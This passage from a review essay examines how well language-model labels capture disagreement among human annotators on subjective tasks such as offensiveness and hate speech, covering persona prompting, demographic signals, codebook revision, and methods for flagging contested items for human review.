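Hasan and colleagues count every change of label as bias, because they want an annotator whose identity makes no difference. A perspectivist would object that real journalists may judge some comments differently from other people, so a changed label could be right. The study can't settle this, because the gold labels are majority votes by three graduate students. It shows that some models' labels depend heavily on a single word in the prompt, but it doesn't show whether those labels match the views of Bangla-speaking women, Hindus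 or journalists.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person, is one way to try to improve its predictions for groups it fits less well. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version by asking, for example, how offensive "a White person" would think a text is. Naming the ethnic group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black annotators' offensiveness ratings but made no difference for GPT-4. It made both models less accurate at predicting Black annotators' politeness ratings.

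Occhipinti and colleagues found out why a persona can make results worse. They compared the gap between a group's average rating and the average of all annotators with the shift in post-trained models' ratings when the group was named. The figures below are in points on the five-point scale.

| | Group's real difference | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.21 | +0.32 |
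| Offensiveness, women | +0.01 | +0.16 |
| Politeness, Black annotators | +0.11 | +0.01 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.11 | +0.12 |

When models answered as Black annotators, their offensiveness ratings shifted in the right direction, but by 1.5 times the real difference between Black annotators and the average. A shift of that size would still bring a model that started at the human average closer to Black annotators' ratings. But the upward shift generally moved the post-trained models' offensiveness ratings further from the human ones, and the persona reduced their similarity to Black annotators by 0.074. Combining "Black" with "woman" reduced it by 0.087. The models also rated texts as more offensive when answering as women, although women's real ratings hardly differed from the average.

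A persona can also bring a model's ratings closer to a group's without capturing how that group differs. Without personas, the models rated the emails as much less polite than people did, about 2.5 on average compared with 3.3. Most personas raised the ratings, which brought them closer to the human ratings, but only 5 of 11 moved them in the direction in which the group differed. Personas made base models more accurate on average for every group, though these models had been less accurate to begin with.

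A similar accident may explain some of the results for hate speech in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026). Three models labelled 500 posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, using 21 personas. All three tended to choose a more serious label than the gold one. Personas such as "right-wing" and "male" were among the more accurate, and they exaggerated the severity less. That doesn't mean their labels matched those that right-wing people or men would give, and the dataset has no annotator demographics to check this against.

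The personas often agreed closely with one another. For GPT-OSS-120B, Krippendorff's alpha among personas that differed in one trait, such as age or religion, was between 0.81 and 0.86. Agreement was lower for Qwen3-32B, at 0.52 to 0.66. Yang and colleagues also compared personas with real annotators from six groups defined by age and ethnicity on two other tasks. Personas had little effect on accuracy overall, but two of the three models became noticeably worse at matching the labels of older African Americans.

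### Why demographics predict so little

Poor prompting is only part of the problem. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on individual annotators' labels from five tasks, including POPQUORN and DICES-350. One version received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

Demographics somewhat improved the model's predictions of how annotators it had already seen would label new texts, and identification numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the numbers made no further difference. For annotators the model had not seen, neither kind of information helped noticeably. When Orlikowski and colleagues divided the known annotators by how common their demographic profiles were, they found that the gains from demographics came mainly from people with a unique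 profile. If a dataset has only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, his profile identifies him just as his identification number does. The model had used such profiles to learn individuals' habits rather than patterns it could apply to similar people.

Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators' characteristics alone explained less than 10% of the variation in labels. Groups can differ widely even when the figure is this low. Suppose 50% of women and 20% of men would call a comment offensive, and there are equal numbers of each. The overall share is 35%, so the total variance is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Each group's share is 15 points from the overall share, so gender accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225, or about 10% of the total, and the rest is disagreement among women and among men.

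Gender doesn't help to predict individual labels here. Someone who guesses "not offensive" for everyone is right 65% of the time. Someone who knows each annotator's gender is right about 80% of the men and 50% of the women, which is again 65% overall. Membership in a small minority group explains even less of the variance. If the group makes up a tenth of the annotators, and 60% of its members object compared with 30% of everyone else, membership explains under 4%. A platform would still want to know about a 30-point gap, so poor prediction of individual labels doesn't prove that groups are treated alike.

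Group differences also depend on the text. Orlikowski and colleagues point to a study that found annotators' race affected offensiveness ratings, using texts chosen specifically to be about race and anti-Black attitudes. A random sample of Reddit comments contains few such texts, so averages over the sample can hide a group difference that matters for them.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, asked when demographics improve predictions of hate speech labels. Adding demographics to the prompt lowered the AUC in five of six comparisons, by up to 8 points. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen "hateful" label above a randomly chosen "not hateful" one, so random guessing gives 50%. The three models they prompted are several years old.

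Training worked better, but only under some conditions. Cai and Zafarani split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset into training and test sets in 1,400 ways. Demographics helped most when annotators mostly agreed on the training comments and disagreed on the test comments. In one favourable split, the AUC was 64.7% with the text alone, 64.5% with randomly shuffled demographics and 66.0% with the real ones, so the real demographics carried a little information.

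These results led them to a model that uses demographics mainly when the text leaves it unsure:

z = z_text + αr

Here z_text is the prediction from the text alone, r is a correction based on the text and the annotator's demographics, and α is a weight that rises from 0 towards 1 as the text-only prediction becomes less certain. Cai and Zafarani built the method on two text classifiers. On POPQUORN, it raised AUC over text alone by about 2 points for one classifier and 4 for the other. On Measuring Hate Speech, where all the test annotators were new, the gains were only 0.2 and 0.3 points. The larger gains are encouraging, but training the method requires labels from many people with known demographics.

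A project that only needs each group's average can correct a model's estimates with labels from group members and collect more of those labels where the model does worst, as *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) proposes. This avoids relying on the persona to be accurate, but people from already marginalised groups may have to do more of the labelling, including of abusive posts.

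### Who is missing from the data

These comparisons need datasets that record who gave each label, and Brown and colleagues note that few do. Even POPQUORN had too few non-binary and Hispanic annotators for Sun and colleagues to study those groups. Occhipinti and colleagues combined at most two traits because narrower groups left too few ratings per text. Models may fit the missing groups worst, but nobody can check this without their labels.

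A representative sample includes too few members of a small minority group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a representative pool of 262 people, the size of POPQUORN's offensiveness pool, will include about five of its members. Getting 50 of them to rate a comment would take a representative sample of 2,500 people, so a project has to recruit from the group directly.

Researchers without annotator demographics can still check whether a model does worse on texts about a particular group. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compares one model's ratings of replies to hate speech with human ratings. Agreement varied with the group targeted by the hate speech, but no group had consistently higher or lower agreement. Replies defending women had the lowest agreement on suitability, but not on every other quality. This check can reveal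 topics that a model handles badly, but it can't show whether the model matches the judgments of people in the targeted group, because those who rated the replies defending women may not have been women.

Languages other than English have even less data. Orlikowski and colleagues studied only American annotators, and Brown and colleagues used only English texts. The Bangla dataset covers a language with well over 200 million speakers, but its gold labels come from three people. Those labels can't show how Muslim and Hindu readers differ over a comment about religion, or which group's reading a model's label would leave out.

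## Whether clearer instructions resolve disagreement or hide it

Some of the readings that a model's labels leave out may exist only because the instructions were vague. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) had people rate the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One comment reads, "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." Annotators might disagree about it because nobody told them whether mild rudeness counts as toxic. One more sentence in the codebook would then resolve the disagreement, and a model could apply the rule to a million comments. But annotators might also disagree because some of them think adults should put up with such remarks and others don't. The same sentence would still make their labels agree, but it wouldn't change their views.

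Higher agreement after a codebook revision doesn't show whether the new rules resolved disagreement or hid it. If vague rules cause most disagreement, replacing annotators with a model loses little once the rules are clear. But if annotators disagree because their views differ, stricter rules only stop them from recording those views.

### Enforcing a rule or recording beliefs

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should decide before it starts whether its labels will apply one rule or record many beliefs. In prescriptive annotation, the guidelines state one belief, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgements, and the dataset works like a very detailed survey. A platform training a classifier to enforce its content policy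 needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. Many datasets fit neither paradigm, because their guidelines are not detailed enough to set one rule and their gold labels discard the differences between annotators.

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, corrects agreement for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

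| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. The annotators who received it tended to disagree about the same posts as those who gave their personal views, so they had probably fallen back on their own opinions. A team that gives annotators two sentences on hate speech may think it is enforcing a standard when it is collecting a few people's opinions.

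Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement, but they are unlikely to have changed anyone's mind. Because the groups were random, the annotators with detailed guidelines would presumably have been about as divided as the first group if asked for their own views. Their kappa of 0.78 shows that people can apply the same rule consistently, but it is not evidence that they agree about what is hateful.

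A platform with a policy to enforce may only need annotators to apply the same rule consistently. Röttger and colleagues point out that anyone can read a written rule and object to it. But somebody has to choose the rule, and they warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. Rulebooks also can't cover every case. Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, and annotators still have to use their own judgement where such guidelines leave gaps.

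### What a better codebook can fix

The best evidence that vague rules cause disagreement among both people and models comes from a codebook that Nakamura and colleagues rewrote as part of their 14-study comparison. Coders had to mark texts about an adversary's domestic politics. With the first codebook, pairs of coders agreed on a text's label only 64% of the time, so the three coders split on 54 of the 100 texts. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. The same three people and 13 models then labelled the same texts again.

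Alpha among the human annotators rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. If the balance of labels stayed roughly the same, they now split on about 26 texts, so the clearer rules settled around half of the contested texts. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the human annotators, and several reached alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse than before. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply longer and more complex instructions consistently.

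The new codebook may explain only part of the human coders' improvement. The three coders were the authors, who had already labelled these texts once and expected the codebook to help. Some of the gain may come from practice, or from an understanding they reached while rewriting the rules and never wrote down. The models' improvement is more convincing because they had only the text of the codebook to go on. Both results come from a single task, and coders probably had no strong personal feelings about it, so they could accept a clearer definition of domestic politics without giving up a moral view.

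A codebook revision that works for one model may not work for another. According to *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), models can differ in how they resolve a point that the codebook leaves unstated. One codebook in the study, on credit claiming, was revised in response to a Llama model's errors. The revision also raised a Gemma model's average F1 score on 172 documents, but only from 70.0 to 71.7 out of 100, and it left that model's labels for credit-sharing texts almost unchanged. A team should therefore test its codebook on the model that will do the labelling.

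Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to keep revising until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements, and then to stop. A team can always push agreement higher, for example by telling annotators to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear, or to count a text as political only if it contains the word "election". The second rule would give an alpha of 1, but the labels would no longer measure what the team set out to study.

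### Sorting public comments for a government agency

Before a US federal agency adopts a regulation, it usually has to invite public comments and respond to them. Officials can't read thousands of letters closely, so they depend on summaries of who supports the rule and why. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when language models sort these comments.

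Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium each labelled 1,260 comments on a proposed rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept SNAP benefits, the main US food assistance programme. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million recipients. Using five versions of the prompt, each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in one or two words.

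Averaged over the prompts, the models' stance labels matched the researchers' own on 93% to 96% of 150 comments, so the models would have looked almost interchangeable in a standard evaluation. But GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into 237 themes on average and Mistral Medium into 137, and changing the model altered the list of themes more than changing the prompt did.

The researchers then gave the models a 17-category rubric that nutrition researchers had developed for an earlier study of the same comments. They ran each model ten times with this rubric and took its most frequent answer.

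| Share of comments | Models name their own themes | Models use the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All four models choose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Models differ on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues conclude that the rubric suppressed deep disagreement without resolving it. The comments still contained the same arguments, but the models now had far fewer ways to describe them. Even so, the models chose different themes for 61% of the comments. Their accuracy on themes, measured against the same 150 comments, ranged from 41% for Mistral Medium to 70% for Gemini.

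The table does not prove suppression, though. Some of the original disagreement was about wording, since two models can describe the same argument differently, and a shared list of categories rightly removes it. The researchers grouped similar phrases to reduce this problem but could not eliminate it. Some of the disagreement that remained may be model error, especially given Mistral's low score. Many comments may also make several arguments, while the form accepts only one. If a shopkeeper complains about spoiled food and about the cost to small businesses, models that each pick one of those points don't really disagree about what the comment means.

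Overlapping categories also cause problems for human annotators. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) had annotators separately judge each criterion in a labelling scheme for persuasive business documents. Nearly half of the sentences that fitted any category fitted more than one, although the scheme treated the categories as mutually exclusive. Stricter definitions might force annotators to choose between two correct labels, whereas letting them choose both would remove the conflict and record that both apply.

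### Forty comments read twice

In a follow-up, Najera and colleagues compared the four models with a human annotator on 40 comments, 10 from each of the four rows of the table above. The annotator and the models first labelled the comments independently. Each model then received all four models' labels and could revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds, with supporting quotations, and could also revise. A program grouped similar labels to determine whether each revision matched an existing framing (a way of describing the comment's main point).

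| | Kept own framing | Moved to another's framing | Introduced a new framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium | 23 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| Human annotator | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Nine of the annotator's 21 revisions introduced framings that no model had offered in the first round, so seeing the models' answers prompted new ideas as well as imitation. For one comment about families who can't afford healthy food, the annotator first wrote that the proposal improves the health of "less-affluent people". The annotator decided this was too narrow because of a quotation a model had picked out, and changed the label to refer to the health of the whole population. No model used that framing in either round.

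But new framings are not necessarily better. The revised label leaves out the "financial limitations" that the comment mentioned. Llama also introduced more new framings than the person did, so novelty alone doesn't distinguish a person's reading from a model's. The annotator tended to write longer labels than the models, and the grouping program may have treated some differences in style as differences in meaning. With only one annotator, we also can't know whether a second person would have found the same framings or nine different ones.

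One example shows what an agency could miss. A convenience store worker opposed the rule because having to display a set number of units at all times would make perishable food go to waste. Two models labelled this as an impact on small businesses, one as a burden on small stores and one as inventory waste. An official who reads about waste might consider lowering the required number of units. Reading that many comments mention "small business impact" would not suggest that change, even if the summary counted supporters and opponents perfectly.

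Another comment came from a trainee dietitian in rural Wisconsin, who described families with few shops nearby. Gemini's first label was "Improves participant nutrition", while the annotator wrote that the rule changes "accelerate food insecurity". The two labels disagree about whether the rule helps or harms. An official reading a summary based on one model's labels would not know that the other reading existed.

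Najera and colleagues want agencies to keep each reading labelled with the model or person that produced it, so that officials can compare the readings. Their study covers one fairly technical regulation, and a more polarising subject might produce different patterns.

### Finding out why people disagree

Before fixing its codebook, a team needs to know which disagreements the codebook caused. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement by reading examples from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which people compare chatbot answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair.

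Answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Unclear requests accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in the chatbots' answers for 14% and 24%. When one user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one answer described such a database server and the other began to act as one. Knowing what the user wanted would settle that disagreement. In another case, a user asked for advice on choosing a necklace, and nothing in the request settles whether 53 words or 356 is the better length. Instructions could tell annotators to prefer the shorter answer, but their labels would then reflect the instruction instead of their own preferences.

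People also disagree when they sort disagreements by cause. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes for 50 examples from each dataset, their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.68 on one dataset and 0.62 on the other.

The format of a task can also create disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge chatbot answers to 720 prompts. The students rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose the better answer in each pair. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the two students who judged an item seldom disagreed strongly about it in both formats. The overlap between the two sets of contested items was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical.

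Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This conclusion may be too strong, because people also change their answers when they repeat the same task in the same format, and the study did not measure how often this happens. Still, a team that sees disagreement in only one format should hesitate to call the items ambiguous.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to infer each annotator's unwritten rules from labels alone. They first record which concepts appear in each text, such as a user asking for advice or a chatbot changing the subject. A program then looks for combinations of concepts that predict when each annotator answers "unsafe". On one dataset of chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, these simple rules predicted 71% to 83% of the labels given by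 five language models.

They then applied the method to the human annotators in DICES-350 and compared each person's rules with rules learned from safety experts' labels. Some annotators called a reply unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. These annotators misunderstood the task, and better training should fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous policy that did not specify whether changing the subject was acceptable.

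They also compared demographic groups to find differences in values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Most millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

In this example, too, a chatbot changes the subject. Oesterling and colleagues attribute disagreement about this behaviour to a gap in the policy when individuals differ from the experts, and to a difference in values when age groups differ. Both explanations may be right. They acknowledge that the two are hard to separate, since anyone who clarifies a policy has to decide whose values it will follow. Their method can show which kinds of reply annotators object to, but not why.

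### Asking for a range

Chen and Zhang ask each annotator for the lowest and highest ratings they would accept, instead of a single rating. A wide range suggests that the annotator finds the item ambiguous. Narrow ranges at different points on the scale suggest that the annotators are sure of their answers but disagree.

The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges. The disagreement score compares how much the ranges overlap with how much they would overlap if people placed ranges of the same width at random. For two people whose ranges are equally wide, it is

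D = w − o / w

where w is the width of each range and o is the length of the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this invented example, both comments get an average rating of 0.5.

| | First person | Second person | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.07 |
| Comment B | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Comment A needs more context, such as the message it replied to. For items like comment B, Chen and Zhang have a small group discuss their ratings and propose a new guideline. They tried both remedies on 50 comments and on 50 pairs of words that people rated for similarity. Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments and by 21.4% for the most ambiguous word pairs. New guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the most disputed word pairs but only 11.2% for the most disputed comments.

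Guidelines may plausibly settle less when people disagree about toxicity than when they disagree about the meaning of "similar", but a tenth of 50 is only five items, and the scores of items chosen for being extreme tend to fall when measured again anyway. Giving context for every item slightly increased disagreement in both tasks, which is a more useful warning. Some people may have become surer of opposing views once they understood a comment better.

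Ranges distinguish unclear items from firm disagreement, but they don't show whether the firm disagreement comes from vague rules or differing views. For tasks with categories instead of a scale, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting annotators select every answer they consider reasonable. An annotator who selects both "yes" and "no" reports an ambiguity that a forced choice would hide.

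### A pilot that asks two questions

Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a revised set of labels for both ambiguous instructions and subjective judgements. This is clearly right for ambiguous instructions, but better instructions are a remedy for subjective judgements only if the project wants to enforce one rule.

A common approach is to refine the guidelines on a small sample and then treat any remaining disagreement as real. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules before five people labelled each item in the main dataset. The paper argues that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement, because the five people all chose different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, since a vague rule usually has two plausible readings and so would rarely produce five different labels.

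A better check, based on the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, would be to randomly divide 20 annotators into two groups and have each annotator label the same 100 pilot items. One group gives its own views, and the other applies the draft codebook. If the first group agrees on an item but the codebook group splits, the codebook is probably at fault. If the first group splits and the codebook group agrees, the rule has made the labels consistent even though people still disagree about the item. If both groups split, the team can rewrite the rule and try it on new annotators, who can't rely on memory or earlier discussions as the coders in the 14-study project could. At the crowdworker prices that Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023, the first round of 2,000 labels would cost about $180.

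Because each group is small, the team should look for patterns across similar items. It also needs annotators from the groups that the labels will affect. If everyone in the pilot shares a background, they may hold the same views on comments that would divide a wider public, and the team will see no need for a further decision in the codebook.

When the pilot reveals a difference in views, someone has to decide whether to record it or overrule it. A language model that helps rewrite the codebook could easily make that decision unnoticed by filling a gap with a plausible rule. The prompt in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to take rules only from a human expert's answers and to leave open whatever the expert did not settle. The resulting rules may still reflect the view of only one expert.

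## Flagging contested items for human review

Even with a good codebook, people disagree about some items. The usual proposal for protecting minority readings of these items is flagging, in which a model labels everything, the project marks the items likely to be contested, and people label or review those. This lets people concentrate on a small part of the collection. But current flags find some contested items and miss many others, and people who see a model's label before they judge often adopt it instead of forming their own judgement.

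### One model's confidence

The easiest way to flag contested items is to use the model's own confidence. The team asks the model for a label and a confidence score from 0 to 100, then sends low-scoring items to human reviewers.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this kind of score with nine models and five datasets of toxic or hateful comments, each dataset with its own definition. They sometimes replaced the right definition with one from elsewhere. Their plain-language account of the work, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), illustrates the difference between definitions with the comment "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but is not hate speech, because it targets no protected group.

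With the right definition, the models matched 82.0% of the datasets' labels, and their average confidence was 88.1%. With a broad definition of gaming toxicity, they matched only 76.4%, but their confidence was 88.5%. They now marked too many comments as toxic, by 13 percentage points, which shows that they had followed the wrong definition. Casanova and colleagues conclude that the score reflects certainty given the instructions, not whether the instructions suit the task. A team that routes items by confidence would therefore get no warning that its definition is wrong.

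Model confidence is also a poor way to find the errors that are hardest to correct by changing the prompt. When a model's first label was wrong, adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected it 34.8% of the time. The rate was 52% for errors made with a confidence of 60 to 70, and 21% for errors made with a confidence above 90. Routing by confidence therefore sends people the errors that a better prompt would more often fix, and automatically accepts the ones it would less often fix. These results come from older models. "Wrong" here also means different from the dataset's label, so some of the uncorrected errors may be defensible readings.

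*Reliable Annotations with Less Effort* (Tavakoli and Zamani, 2025) used several models' confidence scores to decide when to rely on human labels. The data were 1,034 sets of options that Bing had offered to users with ambiguous queries. Crowdworkers had rated each set from 1 to 5 in several ways, including overall quality. Four models also rated the sets and gave a confidence score for each rating. The system accepted the most common model rating if the average confidence was high and the four confidence scores were close together. Otherwise it used the crowdworkers' rating. This reduced the number of human labels by 24% to 45%, depending on the task. Agreement with the crowdworkers, corrected for chance, rose from at most 0.38 for any single model to between 0.76 and 0.85.

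Most of that rise comes from how the test was scored. Flagged items received the same crowd labels that Tavakoli and Zamani used for scoring, so they always counted as correct, and every remaining mismatch came from a label that the system accepted automatically. For overall quality, 143 of the roughly 270 model labels that the system accepted were wrong, or about half, though most were off by only one step on the scale. One of the four models, Cohere's Command R, matched the crowd on 52% of all items without any filter, so high confidence hardly separated good labels from bad ones on this task. Confidence was slightly more useful for preference ratings, where about 49% of the accepted labels were right, compared with 35% to 39% for the three best single models on all items.

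### A forecast of disagreement

A model can give one label high confidence and still predict that many people would disagree, so it makes sense to ask it directly what share of people would choose each label. Ni and colleagues found that these forecasts are often far off on contested items. But flagging only requires ranking items, so the relevant measure is the forecasts' correlation with human disagreement, not their average gap from the human shares.

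Giving the model an option such as "hard to say" provides a cruder forecast of disagreement at no extra cost. Zheng and colleagues found that models chose this option more often on legal questions that divided the annotators. The team can send each item that gets this answer to human annotators instead of recording the answer as a label.

### Rewording, repetition and other models

Other methods flag an item for human review if its label changes when a team rewords the prompt, repeats it, or uses a different model. Nakamura and colleagues tried all three on the 1,400 political texts in their 14-study comparison, so the results are easier to compare than those from separate projects.

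To test rewording, they split the prompt into six parts, including the role, the definition and the classification rules, and switched each part on or off, which gave 64 prompts. To test repetition, they ran the full prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows five of the seven models they tested. The rewording columns give the average Gini impurity of the 64 labels in the seven higher-agreement studies, where 0 means the label never changed and 0.5 means an even split. The repetition columns give the share of texts in all 14 studies whose label changed at least once.

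| | Rewording, coders agree | Rewording, coders split | Repetition, coders agree | Repetition, coders split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.04 | 0.17 | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.05 | 0.16 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 11.9% | 15.0% |

Repeated runs help find contested texts with some models but are nearly useless with others. The three human coders disagreed on 395 of the texts. If the rates in the table held across the whole collection, repeated runs of GPT-OSS-20B would flag about 270 texts, including about 160 of the 395. That is much better than choosing texts at random, but it would miss about 235 contested texts. Repeated runs of Gemma 3 27B would flag 17 texts, including eight of the 395. A team that used Gemma might conclude from its stable labels that almost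 none of the texts were contested.

Rewording the prompt worked with more of the models. However, some prompts left out the classification rules entirely, so part of the variation comes from missing information rather than wording. Rewording also takes 64 calls per text. A panel of 13 models, called once each, separated the two kinds of text slightly more clearly, at 0.25 against 0.075.

Disagreement among the models also predicted disagreement in a larger group of people. At least ten crowdworkers coded a selection of the texts, and their disagreement, measured by Gini impurity, was 0.14 higher on the texts where the models disagreed most than on those where they agreed most. Disagreement between different models is the best-supported signal tested so far, but nobody has compared all the signals by how many contested items each finds for a fixed number of human labels.

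### Vote entropy with six models

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* uses the following score for the split between models:

D = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n

Here pᵢ is the share of models that chose label i, and n is the number of models. The top line is the ordinary entropy of the votes. Dividing by log₂ n, which is 2.585 for six models, puts the score on a scale from 0, when all the models agree, to 1, when every model gives a different label.

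| Votes of six models | Entropy in bits | Score D |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for one label | 0 | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 4, 1 and 1 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| 6 different labels | 2.58 | 1 |

With only two labels, the score can't rise above 0.39, so a team that flags items above 0.5 would never flag a yes-or-no item. The score also ranks a vote of 4, 1 and 1 above an even split between two labels, although the two stray votes may come from weak models, while an even split suggests two plausible readings, each chosen by several models. For a short list of labels, the size of the largest minority may be a better measure.

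*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* describes a project on mathematics tutoring. Two experts had written a codebook with 29 kinds of tutoring move, plus "none". Six models from six developers used an early version of it to label 6,595 tutor remarks. The researchers chose different developers because, in an earlier trial, labels had varied much more between developers than within one. Telling a model to imitate a specific expert, using that person's writing and doctoral thesis, had changed the labels relatively little.

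The researchers then had the two experts label 120 of the remarks on which the models disagreed and give their reasons. A model then rewrote the codebook. With the new version, the six models' combined labels matched 64.9% of the experts' earlier labels on a separate test set, up from 53.4%. Most of the improvement came from the kinds of move on which the models had disagreed most.

This is good evidence that a few hours of expert work on difficult items can help. It is weaker evidence for the value of flagging, because no experts labelled 120 randomly chosen remarks for comparison. The test also measured accuracy against one agreed label per remark, and a codebook that moves models towards the experts' consensus may reduce minority readings as well as errors.

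### Routing videos at TikTok

In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger system. TikTok labels videos for problems such as sexually suggestive content and clickbait, then uses the labels to train its moderation models and to measure how common each problem is. A labelling model estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. If the probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one, the system accepts the label. People review the videos in between.

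The company sets the thresholds so that the combined labels are at least as accurate as human labels alone. This reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. Each model label costs about 7% as much as a human one when the model runs on the company's own machines. However, accuracy is measured against a single correct answer per video. Human annotators scored only 0.73 out of 1 on sexually suggestive content, and some of their errors may reflect different views of what is suggestive.

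When a video goes to people for review, the model's label still counts as one vote. If the first person agrees with the model, the label stands. Otherwise a second person breaks the tie. This reduces the influence of human judgments even if nobody sees the model's label. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a video suggestive and the model labels it acceptable. The final label is "suggestive" only if both people choose it, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). With three human votes, it would be "suggestive" 65% of the time. If only 30% of annotators would call the video suggestive, the chance of that label falls from 22% with three human votes to 9% with the model's vote included.

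Chen and colleagues considered adding a second or third model to save more labour but decided against it. They report, without giving figures, that the extra models often repeated the first model's label and so did little to make the result more reliable. This is compatible with the evidence for flagging items on which models disagree. If a second model agrees with the first on 95% of videos, its vote will rarely change a label, but the other 5% may be well worth human review.

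### When every model agrees and people would not

These flags all come from models, so they fail when the models make the same mistake. For example, six models might label a comment "not offensive" with high confidence, under every wording of the prompt, because they miss a coded insult that mainly the targeted group recognises. The vote entropy would be 0, so nobody would review the comment.

Models share errors. In the toxicity test by Li and colleagues, a panel of 32 models was less informative about how people would split than two randomly chosen people. In the 14-study comparison, two specialists disagreed on about 7% of the texts on which models had agreed most. Those were only 20 political texts. The rate could be much higher for comments that insult a small group, and no model-based signal can reveal that rate.

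A random audit can find contested items that the system missed. People label a random sample of the unflagged items without seeing the model's answers. Some projects already run similar checks. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), human annotators labelled a stratified random sample of 500 Bengali social media posts, under the same instructions as the models, to find systematic deviations in the models' labels. TikTok checks its automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human labels. A single reviewer can find labels that break the rules, but finding disagreement takes several people per item.

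An invented case shows what an audit might require. A platform has 100,000 comments, and the models disagree on 20,000 of them. Of the other 80,000, 2% are comments that 30% of people would call offensive. Nobody would sincerely call the rest offensive, but annotators click the wrong button 3% of the time.

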